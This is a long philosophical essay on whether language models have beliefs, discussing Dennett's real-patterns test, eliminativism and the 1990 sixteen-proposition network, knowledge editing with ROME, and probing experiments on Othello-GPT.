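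Another rival to the belief description is that the program plays good moves. This covers many different programs and mentions neither beliefs nor wants. Belief talk adds something to it when the position stored in the program's memory differs from the one on the board. Suppose we are playing on a wooden board and entering our moves by hand, and we enter a rook move incorrectly. The program will choose a reply that is good in the stored position but may be a blunder, or even illegal, on the wooden board. To predict that reply, we have to know where the program "thinks" the rook is. We could talk about the stored position instead, but that still describes part of the memory by what it represents.

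### When a pattern is real

According to Dennett, the intentional stance works because the behaviour has a pattern, and *Real Patterns* gives a test for whether a pattern is real. He imagines sending someone a picture of black and white dots. The least efficient way to send it is as a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn. A pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

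Suppose a picture consists of 1,000 dots, each black or white. Its bit map needs 1,000 bits, one for each dot. If the dots follow the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on", except that 10 of them have the wrong colour, we can instead send the rule, which is short, and the positions of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 positions, so each exception takes about 10 bits, and all of them together take about 100. The whole description is much shorter than 1,000 bits, so the pattern is real.

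Now let 250 dots at random places have the wrong colour. Listing their positions costs 2,500 bits, which is far more than the bit map. But this is a wasteful way to describe so many exceptions. We can instead go through the dots in order and record whether each one obeys the rule. Since three in four do, a good code needs less than one bit per dot on average. Information theory gives the minimum:

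−(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) ≈ 0.811 bits per dot

That makes about 811 bits for the picture. The total is still less than 1,000 when we add the rule, so the pattern is real after all. If we judged by a particular code, the verdict would depend on which code we chose, even though the dots would be the same. If half the dots broke the rule, no code based on it would save anything.

Dennett does not mention this difficulty. He describes exceptions by listing them, yet he counts the bars as a real pattern in a 900-dot picture where a quarter of the dots are noise. Listing those exceptions at about 10 bits each would take more than 2,000 bits. The bars still count as a pattern under his definition, because it requires only that some shorter description exist. This means we can't show that a pattern is absent by trying a few codes and failing. He does rule out codes made up to suit one picture. We might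 call a picture "F" and send only that letter, but a general code would need a name for every possible 900-dot picture, and most of those names would be about as long as the bit map.

To explain how simple parts can make up something with beliefs, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, unchanged if exactly two were, and off otherwise. Small groups of cells called gliders travel across the grid, and groups called eaters destroy them. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer from such parts, using about ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself. Someone using only the rules for cells could predict everything perfectly, but to find the next chess move she would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised that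 the system was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one.

In this example the intentional stance saves a great deal of calculation, but saving calculation is not the same as giving a shorter description. For an ordinary chess program, picking out one of thirty legal moves takes about 4.9 bits, and about 1.6 bits once the intentional stance has reduced them to three. So "it plays to win" shortens the record of the program's moves and passes Dennett's test. But if the program's choices involve no randomness, its code yields every reply exactly and has a fixed length, so for a long enough record the code is the shorter description. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) raises a different doubt, arguing that data scientists' practice complicates the idea that a simple high-level model is a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour.

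Dennett's test is therefore much easier to pass than Bennett's. "It wants the room to be at 68 degrees" passes Dennett's test because it summarises the thermostat's behaviour more briefly than a full record would, and so describes a real pattern. It fails Bennett's unity condition because the rule about the switch describes the same pattern at least as well.

### A table with every reply in it

Both tests are about behaviour, but a well-known thought experiment associated with the philosopher Ned Block suggests that behaviour is not enough for belief. In it, a machine contains a huge table that lists a sensible next reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply beside it. It talks just as an intelligent person would, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour as well as it predicts the person's. Yet it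 is hard to accept that the machine believes what it prints.

Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An interpretationist can therefore say that good prediction from the intentional stance is reliable evidence of belief in any system we will actually meet. This is reasonable, but interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have beliefs, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to that claim. The interpretationist could also accept that the table has beliefs, because its replies contain the same pattern as a person's.

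The unity condition doesn't exclude the table either. Each line works separately, so no single mechanism covers all the replies that, say, serve to persuade someone to leave a building. But Bennett never claimed his condition was sufficient. He also requires the belief description to explain something, and to do that it must let us predict new behaviour from the behaviour we have seen. He imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. We can sum up Joe's hatreds by saying that he hates the cities he knows that have wards, but this gives us no reason to think he will hate the next such city. If a random process had filled in the table, a thousand sensible replies would likewise give us no reason to expect another.

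If an engineer filled in the table to make it talk like a well-informed person, we do have a reason. Bennett allows that evolution or a designer can provide this kind of reason even for an animal that never learns, so he needs something more to exclude the engineer's table. He mentions, without endorsing it, a possible requirement that two input-output pairs in the same pattern be more likely to share part of their route through the system. In the table, a reply about Paris and a reply about France share only the lookup procedure.

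This might distinguish the table from a language model. OLMo2-1B has about a billion weights, far too few to store a separate reply to every text, so it has to use the same weights for many texts. That alone doesn't show that texts which seem to call on the same belief have more in common inside the model than other texts do. We can find that out only by examining the activations. Anyone who adopts this condition has moved some way from interpretationism towards representational realism.

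### Is usefulness to us a fact about the system?

One can also object that how useful a description is depends on who is using it. The intentional stance saves us work because we are slow at arithmetic and good at imagining what a person would do. A being that could follow every particle would not need it. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. The realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective matter of what is inside a person, while the interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent. If the interpretationist is right, the facts about belief may seem to depend partly on the observer.

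Dennett's reply is that the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. He compares predictions from beliefs with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. People have become rich by selling astrology's patterns, but no one has by betting on them. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* also quotes him as saying that the patterns of belief and desire persist through physical disturbances that might as well be random. For example, a guest who has promised to come to dinner at seven will take another road if the usual one is closed, or a taxi if her car won't start. She would still arrive at seven even if nobody had predicted it. This seems to me a convincing answer to the objection that we only imagine the pattern.

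Dennett allows that there may be two patterns to choose from when we attribute beliefs to someone. He imagines Brown and Jones predicting what Ella will do from different accounts of her beliefs and desires. When their predictions disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. If both do well in the long run, he says, there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs, and we may choose on practical grounds. He also compares beliefs to centres of gravity, abstract points that physicists find useful. His "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is defined just as exactly, but nobody needs it. So usefulness does not create patterns, but on his view it helps determine which ones we take seriously.

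### Names that the model made up

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. They begin with a rival view, proposed by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. On this view, the model passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own.

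In Lederman and Mahowald's example, a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier, and the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because a causal chain connects it with the author's original word. Even a new sentence can borrow its meaning. A program that replaces names in sentences might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, since the words and the grammar come from people's sentences. Lederman and Mahowald think most new text from language models can borrow its meaning in a similar way.

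Invented names are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 was asked to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts under that name without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", apparently Robespierre, who had a role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Probably nobody had called Robespierre by that name before, so the name could not have borrowed its reference from the training text. In a harder task, a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and then describe it using those names, so that the things named would be new as well.

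Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name would still refer without any contribution from the people who gave feedback during fine-tuning, the model's makers or the user. For instance, a random process could have produced the prompt. They find it more promising to say that the reference comes from readers. But a reader can also make sense of word-shapes that the wind has blown in the sand, and they think those shapes mean nothing.

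Lederman and Mahowald hold that a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it is simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately in a wide enough range of other circumstances. A person's desire for coffee meets this test because an explanation in terms of cells would be far more complicated, whereas an apple's "desire" to fall fails it because gravitation is just as simple and predicts better. They think the model's intending "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre would explain its behaviour more simply, and would also predict its answers to further questions. If interpretationism is true, invented names are therefore direct evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that interpretationism is true, only that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that the models have these states.

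They did not measure how reliably models can do either task, but expected success and asked what would follow from it. The Starlight case also has a simpler formal alternative than the ones they discuss. Suppose the model continues sentences about Marion Starlight just as it would continue the same sentences about Robespierre, with the name changed. This rule is only about words, and it predicts the answers to most further questions. We would have to look for questions where it fails, such as whether Starlight ever met Robespierre. The rule predicts the same answer the model would give if asked whether Robespierre met himself, whereas a model that intends to keep the secret should give an evasive or misleading answer. The picture task is a better test, because there is no older name for the new one to replace.

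### Role play, and the chess program again

Henry Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares the views that language models are mindless machines, that they merely play roles, and that they are minimal cognitive agents. On the role-play view, talking about a chatbot's beliefs is useful only in the way that talking about the beliefs of a character in a novel is useful. Shevlin objects that we can make sense of characters because authors and actors with real beliefs and intentions create them. If there is no such agent behind the chatbot's character, we need another explanation for why we can predict its behaviour so well by talking about its beliefs.

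One possible explanation is that the model stitches together patterns from text that people wrote. Shevlin compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. He thinks the comparison fits models before fine-tuning, which drift between voices, better than it fits assistants that keep a steady character, take in new information and use it to act. I am not sure that a steady character rules out this explanation, since fine-tuning could make a habit of speech steady too. Taking in new information is better evidence of belief, because we can use the belief description to make predictions that can fail.

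Belief talk does sometimes fail. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices under the name Claudius. At one point Claudius said it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If we concluded that it believed it had a body, we would expect its behaviour to reflect that belief. But as Shevlin points out, nothing in the system's abilities corresponded to such claims.

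He thinks that belief is still easier to attribute to a machine than many other mental states, because it is a relatively "shallow" concept that does not require a particular inner mechanism. Mental imagery is a deeper concept. People with aphantasia report having little or no mental imagery, yet many of them do well on tasks such as rotating an object in the mind. We say they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. By contrast, if a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say on that basis that he believes eating meat is wrong. Fodor would object that a belief also requires an inner representation with the right structure, so calling belief shallow already favours one side of that dispute.

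If belief is shallow, it is harder to say why a chess program should not have beliefs too. Shevlin replies that a chess program's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people can put into words, and can combine them. A category that included both people and chess programs would be too broad to explain much. He suggests comparing such states on several scales, including how they respond to evidence, how freely they enter into reasoning and how closely they are tied to emotion, instead of asking whether each one is or isn't a belief. Language models would do well on some of these scales and badly on others. For instance, they lose much of what they pick up in a conversation when it ends.

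Shevlin sets aside whether any of these states has content in a demanding sense. A state could respond to evidence and guide reasoning even if we hadn't settled whether it was about the year or only about the word "2023".

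## A 1990 network trained on sixteen propositions and the case for eliminating belief

Representational realists hold that a belief has to be an inner state that carries its content. If they are right, examining a system's internal workings could show that it has no beliefs, however well we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that human beings might turn out to have no beliefs in this sense, and they trained a small neural network to illustrate this possibility.

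### Sixteen statements in 73 numbers

The network has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The input units, each set to 0 or 1, encode a statement such as "Dogs have fur". The first eight encode the animal (11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats, 11110000 for fish) and the other eight encode what it has. Each hidden unit multiplies the 16 inputs by its own 16 weights, adds the products and a further number called its bias, and turns the total into an activation. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations and produces a number between 0 and 1. That makes 68 weights and 5 biases, or 73 numbers in all.

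Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true statements and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The table lists all sixteen, followed in the last row by the statement they added for a second network.

| Property | Code (input units 9 to 16) | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | dogs, cats | |
| paws | 00110011 | dogs, cats | |
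| fleas | 00111111 | dogs, cats | fish |
| legs | 00111100 | dogs | fish |
| scales | 00110000 | fish | dogs |
| fins | 00001100 | fish | dogs, cats |
| gills | 00000011 | fish | cats |
| eggs (second network only) | 11001000 | fish | |

The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither statement was in its training set.

No weight or unit in the network stores only the information that dogs have fur. That proposition switches on input unit 13, but so do nine of the other fifteen, because the codes for fleas, legs and fins include the same unit. Input units 1 and 2 are on for all sixteen propositions, and all four hidden units contribute to every output. Adjusting a weight to change the output for dogs' fur therefore also changes the sums that determine the outputs for many other propositions.

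The second network learned the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues could not match the differences to the extra statement. Both networks classify "Dogs have fur" as true, and any number of others could be trained to do the same. Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks form a "chaotically disjunctive set", with nothing in common in their weights and activations that could figure in a law.

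### What common sense supposes about beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues think common sense is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are semantically interpretable, functionally discrete and causally active. Semantically interpretable states have contents. Functionally discrete states can be gained or lost one at a time. For instance, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

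Ramsey, Stich and Garon explain causal activity with an example about Inspector Clouseau. The butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. We normally assume that there is a fact about whether Clouseau used the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both.

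Many older computer models of memory have this structure. In a semantic network, each stored statement has its own node, which is linked to nodes for the concepts in it. A programmer can delete one statement and leave the rest alone, or check whether a particular search ever reached it. Ramsey and colleagues say that it makes no sense to ask of their own network whether its representation of one statement played a part in a verdict on another. Their argument is then short:

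1. Common sense takes beliefs to be discrete states with contents, some of which are active while others are idle.
2. Networks like theirs have no such states.
3. So if networks like theirs are the best account of human memory, nothing in us fits the common-sense idea of a belief.
4. In that case, there are no beliefs.

The last step needs some defence, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but nobody infers that the planets he described were unreal. But chemists did conclude that phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things, and caloric, a fluid supposed to make things hot, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. They think their network is about as different from a store of beliefs as moving molecules are from a fluid, and they call this a judgement.

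They did not claim that human memory works like their network. They even expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument, since anyone who is sure that people have beliefs can reverse it and conclude that people's minds are not networks of this sort.

Ramsey and colleagues found no formal property shared by all the networks that accept "Dogs have fur", and concluded that believing that dogs have fur would not be a real psychological kind. (They credit Fodor with suggesting this way of putting it.) Their point about the two networks is close to Pylyshyn's point about his lecture audience, but he took the lack of a shared formal property as a reason to keep contents. Whether this lack counts for or against Pylyshyn depends on whether belief generalisations go on making good predictions across all the varied cases.

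Those generalisations apply to very little of what the 1990 networks do. A network of this kind judges one statement at a time as true or false, and never acts on that judgement or draws a conclusion from it. Nothing in the network connects the code 11000011 with dogs. If the researchers had used the same codes for cars and their parts, training could have produced exactly the same 73 numbers. One can therefore doubt that this network believes anything about dogs without appealing to how it stores information.

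### Churchland's charge of stagnation

The philosopher Churchland (1981) had already argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, without relying on any particular model of memory, that eliminativism deserves to be taken seriously. He regards everyday talk of beliefs and desires as an empirical theory, which could therefore be false. Its laws, such as "a person who fears that p wants p not to be the case", work like laws of physics but have contents in place of numbers.

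Churchland thinks that folk psychology has a poor record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, creative imagination or how people catch a ball on the run. It describes learning as the acquisition and storage of beliefs, although infants and animals learn a great deal without language, and handling beliefs must itself be learned. People once also explained the wind and the sea by their moods, so the theory is now applied to fewer things, and we still explain one another hardly better than Sophocles did. Finally, its categories have no visible connection with those of neuroscience, while neuroscience fits well with chemistry and evolutionary biology.

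Fodor replies that belief psychology predicts people's behaviour extremely well, and illustrates this with his story of the caller from Arizona. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote his conclusion that there is "no decisive reason to doubt" that very many explanations by belief and desire are literally true.

Churchland grants that belief psychology has had substantial success, but he does not accept that this makes its categories sound. Alchemists could also do useful things with metals, and he thinks they owed this more to what they learned as apprentices than to their theory of spirits. He adds that a clever alchemist could have borrowed the argument from multiple realisation. The alchemist would say that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, found in any substance that shines and melts when heated, so no chemistry of particles could replace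 it. The same argument could therefore be used to protect any theory, however bad.

This is a good warning about multiple realisation, but the comparison with alchemy fails. By Churchland's own account, alchemical theory followed practice more than it guided it, whereas belief psychology guides our predictions in new cases, such as that of Mary and the note in French. Some of the failures on his list also seem irrelevant. The laws of belief were never meant to explain sleep, and nobody rejects Gresham's law because it does not explain why coins tarnish. Learning is a more serious gap, since a theory of belief should explain how beliefs arise. As for stagnation, Pylyshyn's work on mental images used what people know about distance and time to explain a laboratory result, so belief psychology has produced new explanations since Sophocles' time.

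### Does common sense care how beliefs are built?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, agrees that beliefs are inner causes of behaviour and that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity. Her one reservation is that beliefs rarely come or go strictly one at a time. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, for example, he also stops believing that nobody can ring him.

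Egan's main objection is that Ramsey, Stich and Garon infer too quickly that the representation of a statement has no effects because no distinct part of the network represents it. A representation spread over many units may still cause the output. They would have to show that it doesn't, and Egan points out that they do not try. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with its own effect on the body. The chemical structure that makes it up may have no special place in the laws of biochemistry, yet nobody concludes that the gene does nothing. In the same way, beliefs may be discrete in everyday psychology even if nothing discrete corresponds to them in the theory of the network.

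Egan also asks what evidence there is that ordinary people hold any view about the mechanisms underlying belief. Children of six or seven can explain what others do by their beliefs and desires, but developmental psychologists have found no sign that these children have opinions about whether beliefs are separate structures in the head. Adults agree remarkably well about who believes what, though they know almost nothing about what beliefs are made of.

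On Egan's view, common sense requires only one thing of believers beyond behaviour, which is that their own inner states produce that behaviour. If Martians moved a robot's limbs and speech organs by remote control so that it behaved exactly as a person would, we could predict the robot by supposing that it had beliefs. But it would have none, because its own inner states would not produce what it did. Egan therefore rejects interpretationism, though she requires much less for belief than most representational realists do. The giant lookup table is a harder case for her than the robot, because the causes of its replies are inside the table.

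In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, the philosopher Bogdan uses a similar thought to pose a dilemma for eliminativists. If common sense requires only that some mechanism implements beliefs, no discovery about networks can threaten it. Networks might refute it if it required inner sentences built from symbols, but he finds no good evidence that ordinary belief talk requires them.

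Stich himself later questioned another part of the case. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) point out that "folk psychology" may refer to the theory implicit in everyday talk about the mind, or to whatever information inside our heads we use to predict one another. On some readings, folk psychology makes no claims, so it can't be a false theory. They also remark that explicit arguments from "a mature science will not mention beliefs" to "there are no beliefs" are hard to find.

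These replies are enough to block the conclusion that there are no beliefs, but they don't settle whether the belief about the hotel or the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion. We would like a test for this comparable to the tests geneticists use to find out whether a gene causes a disease. Asking whether he would have reached his conclusion without the belief about the hotel is not enough, as an example from Ramsey and colleagues shows. Alice goes to her office to talk to her research assistant, but if she had not wanted to talk to him, she would have gone anyway to send some e-mail. To find out which desire moved her, we need to know something about the process that actually took place. We can't study such a process in the 1990 network, because it makes no inferences that could have used one stored statement rather than another. In a model that reasons in steps, researchers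 can alter an intermediate state and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Several critics objected that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for beliefs in the wrong place. When the first network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each statement produces its own pattern of values, so perhaps the belief is that pattern.

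Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last even when people aren't thinking about them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas the network has a pattern for a statement only while that statement is its input. Some critics therefore identified the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which lasts when the pattern is absent, as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. But all of this network's dispositions depend on the same weights and biases, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while the others stay idle.

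Chalmers's distinction between standing beliefs in the weights and current judgements in the activations partly answers this, and Egan notes that models built from inner symbols also have to treat the two separately. Network size also matters. With four hidden units, a pattern can hardly have separate parts. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each token, and one part of a pattern can change while the rest stays the same. The direction for the year in OLMo2-7B is one fairly discrete state with its own effect.

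Ramsey and colleagues concede that the discovery of a hidden discrete code in such networks would seriously undermine their argument, though they leave it to the critics to find one. Their table of codes provides something close to one for the statement about eggs. Input units 9 and 10 are off in all sixteen original statements and on only for eggs, so the eight weights from those units do not affect the outputs for the original statements. Suppose we take the first network, which never learned about eggs, and make each of these weights large, positive if the hidden unit it leads to raises the output and negative if that unit lowers it. The network will now accept "Fish have eggs", and its outputs for the original sixteen statements will not change. If we reverse the signs, the network will reject the statement about eggs. Egan mentions another small network, by Forster and Saidel, in which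 one can likewise add or delete a single distributed representation.

However, the edit is less precise than Henry's loss of one memory. It would also make the network accept "Dogs have eggs", so it acts on a word rather than a whole statement.

### Editing one fact in a language model

Language models resemble the 1990 network in using the same weights for many different inputs. To investigate whether the models store facts separately, researchers have tried to change one fact at a time.

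Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". They ran it again after adding random noise to the tokens of the name, which made "Seattle" much less likely. Then they restored activations from the undisturbed run, one place at a time, to see which ones brought back the answer. Activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a strong effect.

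Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a kind of directory. The activations for a name serve as a key k, and Wk is the information that the layer supplies about the thing named. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they first search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Rome". They then replace W by a matrix W′ that yields v* for the tower's key k* and changes the results for other keys as little as possible:

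W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is a matrix that summarises the keys found in a large sample of ordinary text. We can work out from the formula what happens to something else, with key k. It receives the same change as the tower, multiplied by

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

If this fraction is 0, the edit does not change the other thing, and if it is 0.1, the other thing gets a tenth of the change. In GPT-2 XL a key consists of 6,400 numbers, so at most 6,400 keys can have a fraction of 0 with one another. The training text mentions far more things than that, so some of their keys must overlap, though often too little to alter an answer.

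Two features of the method make it doubtful that it edits beliefs. The key is tied to the name, so whatever the model later says about the Eiffel Tower draws on the altered entry, much as every statement about eggs drew on the same eight weights. The edit also works in only one direction. A person who believes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" also believes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", but Meng and colleagues report that the model stores the two separately and that changing both takes two edits.

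A successful edit does not show where the model stored the fact, either. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the layers that the noise experiment picks out with the layers in which edits work best. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers where the experiment gave no reason to think the fact was stored. In the eggs example, too, the eight weights let us control a verdict in a network that had stored nothing about eggs.

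Another question is which other facts an edit should change. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model edited to say that Johnny Depp has a son called Jack. The model should then also say that Jack is the brother of Depp's daughter, Lily-Rose. Across about 5,000 edits, the editing methods they tried often failed to make such related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave better results.

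Junfeng Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, add a step that removes from each edit whatever would affect the directions most used by a large sample of other keys. Models edited this way kept nearly all of their scores on general language tests after 3,000 edits. But Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that many earlier tests were too easy because they gave the model the correct beginning of the answer while it produced the rest, so an early mistake could not cause later ones. When the models had to answer ordinary questions unaided, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods Yang and colleagues tested failed badly.

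Researchers can change a single fact in a language model and leave most unrelated facts as they were, but not reliably, and side effects tend to build up over many edits. The second premise of the 1990 argument is therefore too strong for language models. But this partial control doesn't establish propositional modularity, because facts that can be changed separately aren't necessarily stored separately, and because the methods often change something narrower than a belief.

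The missing consequences are the more serious problem for crediting these models with beliefs. Egan requires inner states with the usual causes and effects of beliefs, though a belief need not have its own place in the network. If an edited model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still sends visitors to Paris to see it, we can't predict both answers from one belief about where the tower is. OLMo2-1B showed a similar split when it stated the year given in its prompt but used verb tenses that fit the old one. Developers can also implant a fact by training a model further on documents that presuppose it, and the same test applies to the resulting model.

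## A network trained on Othello moves, described by a board or by a list of rules

Researchers have altered the intermediate states of a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello to see whether its predictions change. Some think the network keeps track of the board, and others think it only follows many local rules.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the squares played does not directly show who holds each one.

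### Legal moves from a list of squares

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary consists of the 60 squares where players can put a disc. Nobody gave it the rules, showed it a board or told it which squares are neighbours. In a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time. That figure was 5.17% for a version trained on human championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

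The network could not have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with at least 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer of their own, got the error down to 1.7%, compared with at least 25.4% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself rather than read it from the activations. The untrained network's results partly answer this, because its activations also carry some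 information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe could not work out the board from them.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network finish its prediction. They took as many of the network's top moves as the changed board allowed, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that cannot. The average number of errors was 0.12 for the first group and 0.06 for the second, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the adjustment.

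Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so these errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the network got every move right for at least 940 of the first 1,000 boards. The result for impossible boards is especially hard to explain by the statistics of the training games, because none of those games contained such a board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6% when researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player, instead of black and white.

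The choice of labels affects what a linear probe can find. Suppose one number in the network is positive when a square holds the current player's disc and negative when it holds the opponent's. A black disc that stays where it is will make this number positive on one turn and negative on the next, so a linear probe can't use the number to tell black from white, but it can easily use it to tell "mine" from "yours". Storing the board this way also suits the game, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in these terms.

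The linear probe's high score for "mine" and "yours" shows that the activations contain the effects of captures, not just who placed each disc. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well one could predict the discs' colours from who placed them, ignoring every later change. This method was 80% accurate for black and white, better than the linear probe for those labels. For "mine" and "yours" it was 81% accurate, while the linear probe reached 99%.

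Nanda and colleagues could also change the board by adding a single vector for a square at each layer. When they changed a disc's colour in this way, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they removed a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

### How a list of rules could do the same

We can describe the network without referring to a board by listing rules that map moves to predictions. One such rule might be "if the only move so far is C5, then C6 is legal". A network with enough of these rules could predict legal moves without storing anything that corresponds to the state of a square.

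A list of local rules is an alternative to the board only if the rules predict legal moves without using it. Other local rules depend on the board. For example, "C6 is legal if D5 is yours and E4 is mine" mentions only three squares, but the network needs the state of D5 and E4 to apply it. A complete set of such rules has only 960 members, one for each pairing of an empty square with a square where the player's own disc could enclose the opponent's discs. Many local rules might also work out the colours of the discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual units that follow rules, but it still describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to predict moves.

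Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that this happens late in the game. From about move 30, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board correctly. It may be using a shortcut, since most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal. But when they edited the board after move 30, the predictions still followed the edit, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and some more direct rules at this stage.

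### Teaching the network something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that if a network understands games in terms of boards, it should also use the board when it learns a new task from a few examples.

They gave each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on 100 labelled move sequences, and looked at how it labelled other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should label two sequences the same if they lead to the same board, and should often label them differently if they lead to different boards. The table gives the results for a transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, and its accuracy in learning to answer three questions about the board. In both columns the network was also trained on the new task. In the first two rows, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is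 no better than chance.

| Task | Without earlier training on Othello | With earlier training on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different labels for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

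The first two rows fit the board description poorly. After training, the network's first choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the training did not help it treat identical boards alike, and it made the network worse at separating different ones. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards by which moves they allow. Its score for separating two different boards was indeed lower when they allowed the same moves (0.458) than when they allowed different ones (0.625). They also trained another type of network, Mamba, to write out the whole board. These networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on rules of thumb for particular tasks, and cite an earlier analysis of an Othello network that reached a similar conclusion.

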